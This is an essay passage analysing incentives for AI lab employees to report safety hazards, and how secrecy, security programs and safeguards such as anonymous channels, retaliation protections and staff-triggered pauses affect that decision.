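Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to check whether the most advanced systems are safe. By the same arithmetic, if 30 people all saw the same hazard, at least one would report it about 89% of the time, even with shared fear. A small group is therefore more likely to miss a hazard if it is itself divided into compartments, or if everyone in it misjudges the danger. Kokotajlo worries more about misjudgment, which would leave nobody with a concern to report.

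Security teams want compartments because of similar arithmetic. If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, cutting the number of people who know it from five to two lowers the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 4.0%. A lab could recover most of the lost warnings by adding one independent safety reviewer to the compartment. If that reviewer would report a hazard with probability 0.9, the chance of at least one report rises from 58% to 96%, while the chance of a leak rises only to 5.9%.

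### Why labs might be different

AI researchers may be harder to frighten than most employees. Many could find another job quickly, and some joined a lab because they wanted to make AI safe. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* urges staff to object loudly and argues that companies listen because they fear losing the people they need. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was reinstated.

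Employees sometimes speak up even when they feel threatened. At Google DeepMind, dozens joined a discussion of the non-disparagement clause that many had signed, and some openly criticized it, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of the *Washington Post*'s report. One employee said the clause was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

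But this kind of power belongs to large groups. Transformer noted that Kokotajlo, Leike and two other safety-minded employees appeared not to have signed the letter supporting Altman, and within months all four had left or reportedly been fired. A company that cannot do without most of its staff may still be able to do without three people who object to a particular design. Outside options and a sense of mission would probably do more to protect public debate about AI than to protect reports about a specific project (moderate confidence).

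Weak security is also a safety problem. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of national defense projects. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. If a hostile government steals a dangerous model, an open culture at the lab will not stop that government from misusing it.

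Some employees who speak up want tighter controls. If a lab strengthens its security program in response to their warnings and tells employees that it did so, this could persuade them that speaking up works (low confidence). But raising security concerns can also be risky. Aschenbrenner claims that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took such concerns to the board, and Mowshowitz finds the claim credible.

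Companies also have reason to worry that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Transformer acknowledges this worry, but describes good internal channels as a possible "pressure valve".

Kokotajlo replies that secrecy may fail against the rivals it is meant to stop. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would keep model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) away from terrorists, but would tell the public what the newest systems can do. He would also let employees publicly criticize their company's safety case without prior approval. RAND's fourth level would restrict such criticism through publication reviews and social media rules.

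Much of this disagreement depends on how well tight security works. Keeping a dangerous technique from hostile states for years may justify losing some warnings from staff, but if spies get the technique anyway, the lab has silenced staff for little benefit.

### Which safeguards would change the decision?

The closely monitored engineer expects a benefit of 3 from reporting and a cost of 6.4. The table shows how much each term in the decision rule would have to change, with the others held fixed, for her to report.

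| Term | Current value | Value needed | Safeguards that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(identified) | 0.9 | Below 0.33 | Anonymous reports through a lawyer; an outside recipient that removes names, as NASA does for pilots |
| p(punished) | 0.3 | Below 0.11 | Independent review before the lab dismisses anyone who recently raised a concern; clear rules on outside contact |
| L | 20 | Below 7.4 | Compensation or reinstatement; protection for shares and immigration status during a dispute |
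| p(effective) | 0.3 | Above 0.64 | Updates on the investigation; power for staff to trigger a pause |
| B | 10 | Above 21.3 | Financial rewards |
| c | 1 | None is low enough | Training and confidential advice |

Training alone cannot change her decision, because her expected loss would be 5.4 even if reporting took no effort. But it could help colleagues who face less danger and don't know how to report.

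Beri and Baker recommend rewards like those of US financial regulators, which pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. A reward that depends on success has the same effect as a larger B. But if no law has been broken, there is no penalty to share, so these rewards would do little to encourage employees to raise the ambiguous concerns that labs are likely to stop hearing about first.

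Legal remedies mostly reduce L. LawAI explains that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can typically sue or file a complaint to seek money or her old job. The process may take years, and money may not restore her reputation. Large enough awards could also lower p(punished) by deterring employers, as punitive damages seem to have done under the public policy exception.

Labs can raise p(effective) by giving employees some of the power to act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting technical staff, as well as leaders, start an emergency pause. Staff could then act without first persuading a reluctant manager, but false alarms would stop work needlessly, so the lab would need a quick way to review them.

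Safeguards that hide an employee's identity can conflict with an insider-risk program, because security staff need to identify thieves. Lowering p(punished) for permitted reports and raising p(effective) conflict with the program much less, and modest improvements to both could be enough to get an employee to speak up. If p(punished) fell to 0.15 and p(effective) rose to 0.4, the engineer would expect a harm of 3.7 and a benefit of 4, so she would report even though her employer still logged everything she did.

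The researchers OpenAI dismissed asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. Such rules would reveal few secrets, but they would work only if the security team also had to follow them and employees could see someone rely on them and keep her job.
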